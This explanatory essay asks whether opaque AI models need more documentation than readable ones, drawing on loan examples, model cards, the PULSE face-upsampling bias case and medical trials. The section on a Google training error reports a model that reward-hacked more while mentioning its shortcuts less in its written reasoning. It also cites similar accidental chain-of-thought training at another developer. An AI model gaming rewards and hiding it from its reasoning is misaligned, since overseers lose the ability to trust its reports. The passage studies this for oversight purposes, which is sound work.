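# Black-box and white-box AI systems, and whether documentation matters more for opaque models

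## What black-box and white-box systems are, and what documentation contains

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a decision to approve or refuse the loan. In a white-box system, a person can trace how any input leads to its output. In a black-box system, people cannot do this, either because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The part of a system that does the calculating is called the model, and it is described as opaque in a black-box system and readable in a white-box system.

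Documentation is written information about a system's purpose, data, design choices, tests, limits and use. A common argument is that it matters more for opaque models than for readable ones, because if nobody can read the model, people have to rely on what its makers wrote down. Judging this argument requires being clear about what it means to be unable to read a model and what the documents contain.

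### How four kinds of model work

A rule-based system holds a set of rules, often written by hand, of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". The program compares the facts of a case with the conditions and returns the conclusion of a rule that applies. In a variant called a rule list, the first matching rule decides. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, trace the effort to explain such programs back to the medical system MYCIN and related systems around 1982. The earliest explanations were reasoning traces, in effect printouts of the logic the program had followed. Rosenfeld and Richardson think these suit debugging better than other uses, because readers must already understand the technical content to follow a trace.

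A decision tree is a branching series of questions, which a learning algorithm usually chooses using past cases. As Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, each internal node tests one feature of the case (is income below some threshold?), each branch represents an answer, and each leaf gives the outcome. Every path from the top to a leaf can be written as one if-then rule, so a tree with eight leaves is equivalent to eight rules.

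A neural network consists of layers of units that operate on numbers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer takes those results as its inputs. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on example cases.

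A generative adversarial network (GAN) is two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output such as a picture of a face. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling them apart and the generator gets better at fooling it. Afterwards, the generator can work alone. NVIDIA researchers built one such network, StyleGAN, in 2018. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes how StyleGAN converts 512 random numbers into 512 others and feeds a copy of these to each of 18 layers. The layers build up an image from 4 by 4 pixels to 1024 by 1024, while further random noise fills in details such as hair. Because the input is random, a generated face has no "reason" behind it of the kind a loan refusal might have.

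### One loan, two models

Suppose a lender uses this rule list:

1. If the applicant missed a loan payment in the past twelve months, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt payments take less than 35% of monthly income, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant has missed no payments, earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,200 a month on existing debts. Line 1 does not apply. Her debt payments take 40% of her income, so line 2 does not apply either, and she is refused the loan under line 3. She can check the arithmetic, see that the answer would change if her payments fell below 1,050, and argue that the 35% threshold is badly chosen.

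Now suppose the lender uses a neural network with 100 inputs drawn from her application and credit history, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output, a score between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit has 100 weights and one bias, so each hidden layer has 10,100 numbers. The output unit adds 101, for a total of 20,301. This is a very small network by current standards.

She could be given a printout of all these numbers. Scoring one application by hand would take her 20,100 multiplications, or about 56 hours at ten seconds each. She would have a score, perhaps 0.43, but would understand the reason for it no better than before. For example, a weight of −0.82 from "income" to unit 37 of the first hidden layer means that a higher income lowers the sum at unit 37. But unit 37 doesn't correspond to anything that anyone has named, and whether a lower value there helps or hurts her depends on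 the 100 weights leading out of it and on the values of the other units.

### Where readability runs out

The example compares two ends of a scale. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions the habit of calling whole families of models interpretable and divides the idea of a transparent model into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

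The three-line list easily passes the first two tests, and the third hardly applies because a person wrote the list. The loan network fails all three. On the third, Lipton points out that the methods for training deep networks work well in practice, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Some systems fall between black-box and white-box. If a decision tree with 512 leaves is evenly balanced, each applicant passes through only nine questions, a path that a person can follow in a minute. But the whole tree contains 511 questions, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. For this reason, Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed to produce one output. Guidotti and colleagues similarly distinguish global interpretability, which is understanding the model's whole logic, from local interpretability, which is understanding the reasons for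 one decision. An applicant wants to know her own path, whereas an official checking whether the tree treats two neighbourhoods alike needs to know all of them.

A forest of small trees is hard to understand for a different reason. In a forest of 500 trees with eight leaves each, anyone can read a single tree in a few seconds. But the forest decides each application by counting the trees' votes, so an honest account of a refusal might have to list 290 trees that voted against the applicant, each on its own grounds. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a very large number of simple rules also stops a person from working out the decision by thought alone. Lipton goes further and suggests that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network.

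Nobody has fixed where the line between white-box and black-box models falls. Some of the work that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed used size (the depth of a tree, the number of rules, the number of conditions) as a stand-in for difficulty, and none of it ran real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still follows this convention, adopting Lipton's tests and capping the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. That is a sensible working rule, but those trees count as "readable" because of the cap the researchers chose, and a reader with more time or expertise might cope with a larger tree.

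The other two tests are also less clear-cut than they seem. A two-line rule that refuses a loan "if feature 212 exceeds 0.6" is easy to follow but meaningless to the applicant, which is why Lipton requires the inputs themselves to have a meaning. Even a meaningful input can mislead. In a linear model, which simply adds up weighted inputs, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The meaning of the third test has changed over time. Lipton was referring to the training algorithm, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies the term to any model whose mathematical route from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that definition would let the loan network pass once the lender published its weights.

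### Complex, secret, or open to inspection

That last mistake comes from a wider confusion, because people have long used "black box" to mean two different things. Guidotti and colleagues define black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. Their examples include deep neural networks, whose logic is too complex to follow, and COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, kept its formula as a trade secret.

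A model can be secret without being unreadable, and the reverse is also possible. If the lender kept its three-line rule list secret, the list would be a black box to applicants but readable to the lender's own staff, and publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing all 20,301 of the network's weights would end the secrecy but leave the network just as unreadable as before. Organisations can also add opacity, whatever the model, by spreading a decision across departments and suppliers.

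"White box" has a second sense, which causes more confusion. Auditors and security testers say they have white-box access when they are allowed to examine a model's internals, such as its weights. Auditors distinguish several levels of this access. It permits tests that nobody can run from outside, but it does not make the model readable. An auditor with white-box access to the loan network has the same 20,301 numbers as the applicant with her pencil, plus better tools. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the system, including the training data, the code, internal test results and the documentation.

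### What the documents hold

The documentation itself comes in several standard forms, which differ in who writes them and in what they describe.

A datasheet is a description of a dataset, written by the people who created it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators are supposed to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer them as the work proceeds. For the loan network, a datasheet would record where the past loans came from and what information is missing from them. Missing information is usually a serious problem in lending, because nobody knows whether the people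 the lender refused would have repaid. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the datasheets, because they hoped the questions would make creators reflect and perhaps change course. They also state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

A model card describes a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages, to accompany the model when its developers release it. The card has nine sections:

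- model details
- intended use, including uses to avoid
- factors that may affect performance, such as skin type or lighting
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The most important part of the documentation is the results, which developers should report separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues cite a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired both women and Black people. But it hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory, and Black women for neither job.

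Two features of the card matter particularly for opaque models. First, it describes a model almost entirely by its purpose and performance, so a developer can complete one without understanding how the model produces any single output. The same nine headings would work for the rule list. Second, the card allows omissions. Mitchell and colleagues accept that details of the training data may be impossible to provide, and they do not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

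A system card serves the same purpose but is longer and covers a deployed system, which may include filters, tools and usage rules around the model. The developer writes and publishes it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system writes a technical file for regulators that covers the system's purpose, design, data, testing, risk management and human oversight. The provider does not have to make this file public.

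How useful any of these documents is depends on its reader. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* says that a plain one-page summary may suit an ordinary consumer but be useless for an audit in a high-stakes setting. It also warns of companies burying key facts under many less important ones. It adds that the risk of giving away trade secrets is greater with black-box models, because details of their specification may help a competitor reverse-engineer them. Developers of black-box models therefore have an extra reason to write less.

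Test records have recently started to move into separate documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that would combine three things now kept separately: the reporting fields from model cards, facts about the benchmarks (the standard tests), and logs of individual test runs with their prompts, answers, scores and settings. A reader could then trace a headline score back to the run that produced it.

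### The archivists' argument

Another kind of document, the process record, comes from outside computer science and sets out how people made or used a system and who decided what. Archivists call such material paradata. The word began in survey research in the late 1990s, when the sociologist Mick Couper saw that keystrokes and cursor movements recorded during a computerised questionnaire could help researchers evaluate it. Makers of digital reconstructions of historical sites later adopted paradata to record which parts rested on evidence and which on guesswork. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, use the definition from the archival research project InterPARES, which covers the methods and tools people used to make or handle a record, and who those people were.

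Cameron and colleagues argue that existing record-keeping assumes human agency. An older school of archivists, led by Hilary Jenkinson, held that organisations produce trustworthy records as a by-product of ordinary business, without later readers in mind. If a clerk sorted the files, there was a memo, a policy and, failing those, the clerk himself, who could explain what he had done. An opaque AI tool that sorts the same files may leave none of this behind. ISO 23081, the international standard for records metadata, has headings for information about the record, the rules, the agents, the business activities and the records management processes. Cameron and colleagues cannot say which heading an AI tool's activity belongs under, because the tool behaves partly as an agent and partly as a process. They conclude that archivists must create the missing documentation deliberately.

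Cameron and colleagues draw on Norman Mooradian for what documentation should contain. He proposed an "AI record" in three parts: an assessment of the risks and benefits before adoption, technical documentation of the design and testing, and a record of the specific path that led to each decision. Datasheets and model cards fit within the second part. The third part is the hardest to produce. For the three-line rule list, it is just the log entry "line 3". For a neural network, Cameron and colleagues expect that archivists will often need a second AI tool to reconstruct the first one's logic, which yields only an approximation of the path.

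The argument has weak spots. Some heritage specialists regard paradata as needless jargon. Mark Mudge called its boundary with metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agreed that the process needs documenting. The contrast with human agents is also less clear-cut than it appears. Lipton observes that people's explanations of their own decisions probably do not reveal how their brains reached them, and that humans pass none of the three transparency tests. The clerk can still give an answer that others can question, and can be held responsible for it. A process record can preserve something similar for an AI system by documenting who chose the tool, for what purpose and on what evidence, without requiring anyone to inspect the model.

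### PULSE and its model card

A GAN-based system from 2020 shows what a card can add once a model is already in use. PULSE, the work of Menon and colleagues at Duke University, takes a blurry photograph of a face and returns a sharp one. One of its authors is Cynthia Rudin, better known for arguing that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. PULSE trains nothing of its own and instead searches the faces that StyleGAN can generate. It starts from a random point among StyleGAN's possible inputs, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the blurry photograph and measures the difference. Then it shifts the input numbers to reduce the difference and tries again, 100 times in the published experiments. In symbols, it looks for an input z such that

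‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ ≤ ε

where G is the generator, DS shrinks the picture, I is the blurry photograph and ε is a small tolerance. Many quite different faces satisfy this condition for the same photograph, and nothing in it favours the face of the person who was actually in front of the camera.

In June 2020 someone entered a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a public demonstration of PULSE, and the system produced the face of a white man. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 165* dates the episode to 20 June. The authors added a model card afterwards, as their notices show. In an earlier notice, preserved in a copy of GitHub's *PULSE* page, they conceded that the system seemed to produce white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and they promised a new section in the paper. In the later version, in Ecosyste.ms' *PULSE* entry, they wrote that the paper now included the section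 and a model card. The conference abstract of Menon's *PULSE* mentions neither. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the sequence for The Gradient in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), thought the authors had responded well.

They had missed the problem because of their test data. Menon told The Register, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that about 90% of the celebrity photographs they tested on showed white people. He had also tried the tool on himself: "Sometimes it worked, but a lot of the times it would make me white."

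The card describes the face version as an art project that makes pictures of imaginary people and rules out using it to identify anyone, so someone who had read it would not have mistaken PULSE for a forensic tool. It also names the generator's training data, discloses the imbalance in the test photographs and states that the new tests by group were small.

On the bias itself it is oddly quiet. The paper's new section says that StyleGAN yields white faces much more often than others, and quotes an analysis that put the share at 72.6%. The card never states in plain words that PULSE tends to turn people of colour into white people. Its one measure by group is the success rate, the share of runs in which PULSE found any face that shrinks down to the input. By that measure, white faces did worse than every other racial group except Black faces:

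| Group in the test photographs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |

A white face generated from Obama's photograph counts as a success if it shrinks correctly. The paper acknowledges that the measure ignores the diversity of the faces found, but a careful reader of these figures could conclude that the system slightly disadvantaged white users. According to one caveat, modelled on the example cards in Mitchell and colleagues, the evaluation does not capture race, but the table shows that it does.

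The card also reports that PULSE never failed to find a face in the original experiments, but it doesn't give the number of images. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) later ran PULSE on 30,000 celebrity photographs, with twice the usual number of steps, and got no output for 7,908 of them.

Readers could not determine the cause of the bias from the card either. Researchers argued in public over whether the training data explained it. Yann LeCun of Facebook stressed the data, while Timnit Gebru, a co-author of both the datasheet and the model card proposals, objected that data is never the only factor. Menon and colleagues tested several features of their own search, found little effect and pointed to StyleGAN. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) later ran PULSE with a generator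 trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. When they swapped the proportions, the errors swapped as well.

Simple arithmetic illustrates their explanation. Suppose a blurry picture is twice as likely to have come from a cat as from a dog. If the data contain four dogs for every cat, the chance that the picture shows a dog is still 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always returns the likeliest answer will therefore return a dog every time, although a third of such pictures show cats. The unbalanced data introduces the bias, and the method makes it much worse. Jalal and colleagues proposed drawing a face at random in proportion to its probability instead, and in their tests this made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) again found pronounced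 racial bias in PULSE when its training data were unbalanced. For more on bias, the card refers readers to a study of StyleGAN, which could not have covered PULSE's search.

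## The case that records matter most when a model cannot be read

A better model card could have stated PULSE's bias plainly, but no card could have explained how the search arrived at one particular face. People who think documentation matters more for opaque models accept that limit. They argue that someone who cannot follow the calculation has to judge the system on other evidence, most of which exists only if somebody wrote it down.

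The most developed version of the argument comes from legal scholarship. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that knowing what a model computes is often not enough to judge whether its decisions are justified, and that anyone judging it also needs an account of how its developers built it. Their argument is about machine learning in general, so a further step is needed to show that opaque models especially need records.

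### Seeing a rule and understanding it

Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that people usually confuse. One is inscrutability, when a model's rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Such a model is opaque because it is complex, not because someone is keeping it secret. A model is easier to follow if it is linear (equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output), monotonic (raising an input always pushes the output the same way) and continuous (small changes never cause jumps), and if it has few inputs. People can plot a model with two or three variables on a graph, but not one with a hundred.

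These help people understand a model, but a model can lack one of them and still be readable. Anyone can follow the three-line loan list, even though it isn't continuous. Someone earning 3,000 a month with no missed payments is approved with debt payments of 1,049 and refused with debt payments of 1,050.

A model is nonintuitive, in their terms, when people can see the rule but cannot work out why it should hold. One of their examples comes from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on this finding would fit on one line and be fully readable, but reading it would not show whether the browser reflects something about the employee or is a coincidence.

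The distinction matters because people who ask for readable models often hope to judge the rules by common sense once they can see them. Selbst and Barocas agree that this works when a rule is clearly sensible or clearly outrageous. But developers use machine learning largely to find patterns that people would not have thought of, and common sense is a poor guide to those. People can reject a sound pattern because it is unfamiliar, or accept a false one because somebody has made up a plausible story about it. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much, since the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

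They propose asking why a model has the rules it does, as well as what those rules are. The people who built the model are the ones who can explain why.

### What a lender would have to explain

Selbst and Barocas think that judging a model requires knowing at least three things: the values and constraints that shaped how its developers framed the problem, how the model reflects them, and how its outputs feed into final decisions. They work through all three for credit scoring.

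A lender might want to minimise unpaid loans, maximise profit, or reach people whom other lenders overlook. It also has competitors and limited money, skilled staff and data. Before credit scoring spread, lenders worked with borrowers throughout the loan to make sure they repaid. A lender that went back to this today would probably have to charge everyone higher interest, and might go out of business.

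Developers then turn these aims and limits into technical choices. The most important is the target, the quantity the model predicts. A lender seeking to maximise profit might predict expected profit per applicant, while a cautious one might predict the likelihood of default. A lender trying to reach overlooked borrowers might also predict default, but pay for unusual data about people with thin credit histories. Developers also decide how to label examples, how to handle extreme values and which cases to hold back for testing.

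Finally, someone decides what to do with the score. One lender might automatically refuse everyone with a predicted chance of default above 50%. A local credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who would accept almost any rate, and charge them more than their risk justifies. We can condemn that practice without looking at the model. Selbst and Barocas give COMPAS, the reoffending score, as a real example of a model whose use has drifted from its purpose. Its makers designed it to identify people who needed more help after prison, but courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial.

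They then imagine a lawsuit against a lender that scores applicants partly on their social media activity. The scores predict default well, but journalists find that they disadvantage Black applicants, some of whom sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The lender has to show that it had a good business reason for the practice, and the court has to consider whether an equally effective method would have done less harm.

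If the law required only an intuitive link, the lawyer would ask the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She could answer only that "the data says so", and the lender would lose. With documentation, she could show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it reduced the racial gap. Or the documentation might show that the team had found more intuitive inputs that worked just as well but were too expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas do not think either answer automatically clears the lender, and they are less comfortable with the one about cost. They argue that a court should hear such reasons, and that nobody could have learned them by examining the model.

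The file in this example could also hurt the lender. If the engineers had tried and dropped a version with the same accuracy and a smaller racial gap, the plaintiffs would find that better alternative in the file. Lenders therefore have a reason to document less, though how far they and other developers do so is a separate question.

### The missing step

This argument does not depend on the model being opaque. The engineer's social media rule could have been a single line. An applicant who reads the three-line loan list can see that the threshold is 35%, but not who chose it, whether anyone tried 40%, or whether the lender meant to avoid losses or a certain kind of customer. Selbst and Barocas make a case for documenting every consequential model.

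People can use common sense to catch the obviously bad rules in a readable model, but not in a model that nobody can follow. A readable model therefore needs documents mainly for the strange cases, whereas any case could be strange in an opaque one. How much more an opaque model needs documents depends on what people can find out without them, either by reading a readable model or by querying an opaque one, which means feeding it made-up cases and watching the results.

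| Question | By reading a rule list | By querying an opaque model | Only from a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs count? | Yes | Partly | No |
| What would change this result? | Yes | Yes, for the changes tried | No |
| Who was in the training data? | No | At most hints | Yes |
| Why this target? | No | No | Yes |
| Where was it tested? | No | No | Yes |
| What changed between versions? | Yes, with both copies | Partly, with both versions | The reasons |

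Querying can reveal more about a model than people sometimes assume. A tester who can submit applications to the loan network can raise the income, lower the debts and find out what would have turned a refusal into an approval. Finding out which inputs affect the decision is harder because inputs can matter in combination. The network has 100 inputs, so testing each one alone takes 100 changes to a given application, testing every pair takes 4,950, and testing every group of three takes 161,700. The lender has to allow these repeated queries, and an ordinary applicant gets only one answer to one application.

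The table supports the position less than its supporters might hope. Readers cannot see the training data, target or testing history in either kind of model, so a record of them is just as necessary for the rule list. (If an expert wrote the list by hand, there is no training data, but readers can still reasonably ask which borrowers the expert had in mind.) The information readers lose when a model is opaque is mostly in the top two rows, and standard documents do little to replace it. A model card might list the 100 inputs, but it would not tell the woman with 1,200 a month in debt payments which of them led to her rejection.

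The better argument for documenting opaque models rests on the row about testing. A record of tests is useful for any model, but for an opaque one it is also the main evidence of what the model does. The simpler argument, that documents make up for opacity, doesn't quite work, because the questions documents answer best are ones that reading the model would not have answered anyway.

### What a clean set of tests proves

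Suppose a regulator wants to be sure that a lender's model never refuses someone because her income is too high. The regulator can check this in a minute by reading the rule list. Line 1 does not involve income. In line 2, a higher income makes debt payments a smaller share of income, which can only help the applicant. Line 3 applies to everyone else. This check covers every possible applicant, including people who have never applied.

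The regulator has no such shortcut for the loan network if it cannot analyse the network's weights. Even if each of the 100 inputs were only a yes or no, there would be about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible applications, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 40 million billion years. The regulator has to test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest.

Statistics gives the strength of that conclusion. Call the true failure rate p, and suppose the testers draw n cases independently from the kind of applicants who interest them. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, which puts the limit at

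(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 tests, this upper limit is 0.1%, or one applicant in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

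A limit of 0.1% sounds reassuring, but it depends on facts about the tests that nobody can recover from the number alone.

PULSE's model card reported no failures to find a face but left out the number of images tested. Zero failures in 30 images would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and without that number, the result is compatible with almost any rate.

The limit also depends on who was in the test. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applicants were self-employed, the limit for self-employed people is 3/60, or 5%, which is fifty times the overall limit of 0.1%. For a group that the testers left out, the test provides no limit. Suppose the network wrongly refuses 20% of recent immigrants, none of whom were in the test, and they later make up 10% of applicants. This group alone would produce an overall failure rate of 2%, twenty times the limit that the lender had calculated in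 good faith.

The cases also have to be independent. If the testers took 300 real applications and made ten slightly different copies of each, the model would probably treat most copies alike, so the amount of evidence would be closer to that from 300 tests than from 3,000.

The hardest thing to see from outside is how many models the developers tested. A model that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developers build 20 such models and test them separately, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They could then release a model that passed and publish its result, which would be true but would badly mislead a reader who didn't know about the other 19. Selbst and Barocas want documents to include the paths that developers considered and did not take. Their reason is legal, but the same information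 also affects how a reader should interpret the test result.

A test record would address all four problems if it included the sample's size and make-up, how the testers chose the cases, and the number of earlier attempts. This is the strongest reason to ask for more documentation of opaque models.

A regulator who can read every branch of a rule list doesn't need a sample to answer questions like the one about income. But reading the list won't show whether borrowers approved under it repay their loans. Both readable and opaque models therefore need accuracy tests and records of those tests.

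### The medical version

Doctors have long relied on tests of treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still unsure why it works. Evidence that patients do better with such treatments justifies their use.

Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have badly misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed otherwise. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements were developing more cancer and dying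 more often than those who did not.

Applied to AI, the argument is that hospitals should judge an opaque diagnostic model as they judge a drug. Developers would name the tasks it is for, test it on data from varied settings and compare it with current practice in trials that follow real patients. Hospitals would use it only for those tasks and keep checking it. An engineer with a good theory of loads and materials can predict how a bridge will behave before anyone builds it, but a doctor who lacks a comparable theory has to rely on results, and therefore on the people who recorded them.

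That contrast supports asking more where understanding is weaker, but "understanding" here means knowing the causes of a disease, not being able to read a model. A short rule list learned from hospital records also captures correlations that nobody may be able to explain, so its readability would be no reason to skip the trial.

Mammography offers a good example of a strong test record. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the scans by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious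 areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

None of this required anyone to explain how the system scored a scan. The trial also measured how patients fare when radiologists work with the system, which is what a hospital most needs to know. A test of the software alone would not have shown whether radiologists tended to trust it too much or too little.

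The details in the record matter as much as the headline. The last row was the trial's main outcome, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it as a 12% reduction. That figure comes from 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure. They succeeded, fairly narrowly, but did not show that it was better. Someone who had only the summary could easily believe more than the trial supports.

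The record also shows the limits of the evidence. According to ecancer, the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity. A clinic with a different machine and newly qualified staff can see that the results may not apply there.

Medical researchers have agreed on what such reports should contain. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Authors should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained and selected the input data, what they did with poor-quality inputs, how people and the system worked together, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they learned from analysing its errors. Without the version number, a hospital buying the software years later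 would not know whether the trial had tested the same product.

TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate models for predicting a diagnosis or an outcome. Its 27 items include where the data came from, who the patients were, how the researchers handled missing values and chose the sample size, what they did about fairness, and how well the model performed. It applies the same checklist to traditional regression, which is often readable, and to machine learning, so it evidently does not treat readable models as needing less documentation. On this point, the medical guidelines are in tension with the claim that opaque models need more.

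### A training error at Google

The records discussed so far cover tests of a finished model. Sometimes the crucial fact is how developers trained the model, and even careful observation of the finished model can mislead.

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the grader's checks and does nothing else useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by reward hacking less or by writing about it less, and training rewards both equally.

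According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

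If the features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80, a much smaller decline than that in the vocabulary.

A reader who had only the written reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by more than half and would probably have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. A reader who also examined the solutions could have discovered, without any record from Google, that shortcuts were increasing. But that reader would not have known why the reasoning mentioned them less. The explanation depends on two facts from the training record. The reasoning had been exposed to the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where Google removed that exposure.

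The evidence is limited to one comparison and one small run, which was not part of any model that Google released. Still, it illustrates a difference between the two kinds of model better than any of the loan examples. When line 3 of the rule list leads to a refusal, line 3 is the reason, with no separate commentary that could stop matching it. A language model's commentary can stop matching the actual reasons for its output, and its developers may be the only people able to notice.

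They may also fail to notice it or write it down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at another developer. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood Research argues that such training could lead people to miss bad behaviour, or to mistake it for an error because the reasoning looks innocent. It adds that the problem could spread if developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next one. It also notes that Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely much on written reasoning, so the accidents damage those claims less than they might have.

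### When test records go out of date

The main objection to relying on records is that they describe the past. A lender might test its network thoroughly while interest rates are low and wages are rising. When rates go up and employers lay people off, the applicants change, and so may the relation between their circumstances and their chances of repaying. The 3,000 clean tests are still in the file, but the limit of 0.1% applied to the earlier applicants. Selbst and Barocas remark that a model's results on held-back data can fail to predict its performance in real use for countless reasons.

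A record can fall behind even when conditions stay the same, because people invent new tests. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which affects how far anyone should trust that reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

Careful records are especially vulnerable to this problem because they take so long to produce. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, followed participants for two years after screening, and published its full results in January 2026.

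Readable models go out of date too. The 35% threshold might suit one economy and be much too strict in another. But someone who knows that rising interest rates are pushing up debt payments can look at line 2 and predict that it will turn away more people, before any new applications arrive. With the loan network, the lender would have to wait for those applications to see the effect. The objection therefore makes an old record of an opaque model less useful, but it also makes an up-to-date record more necessary.

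The usual reply is to keep testing. Kristina Lång, the mammography trial's lead author, said via ecancer that hospitals should introduce AI cautiously and continuously monitor how its effects vary between screening programmes and over time. Documentation would then be an ongoing log of the system's performance more than a one-time certification.

Monitoring has its own delays, however. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In breast screening, the cancers that a programme missed are found over the following two years, and there are few of them. In the trial, about 53,000 women screened with AI had 82 such cancers. If worse performance by the system raised that figure by a fifth, to 98, the increase of 16 would be less than twice the variation of about 9 that chance alone typically produces.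 After two years, a programme of that size might still not be sure that anything was wrong.

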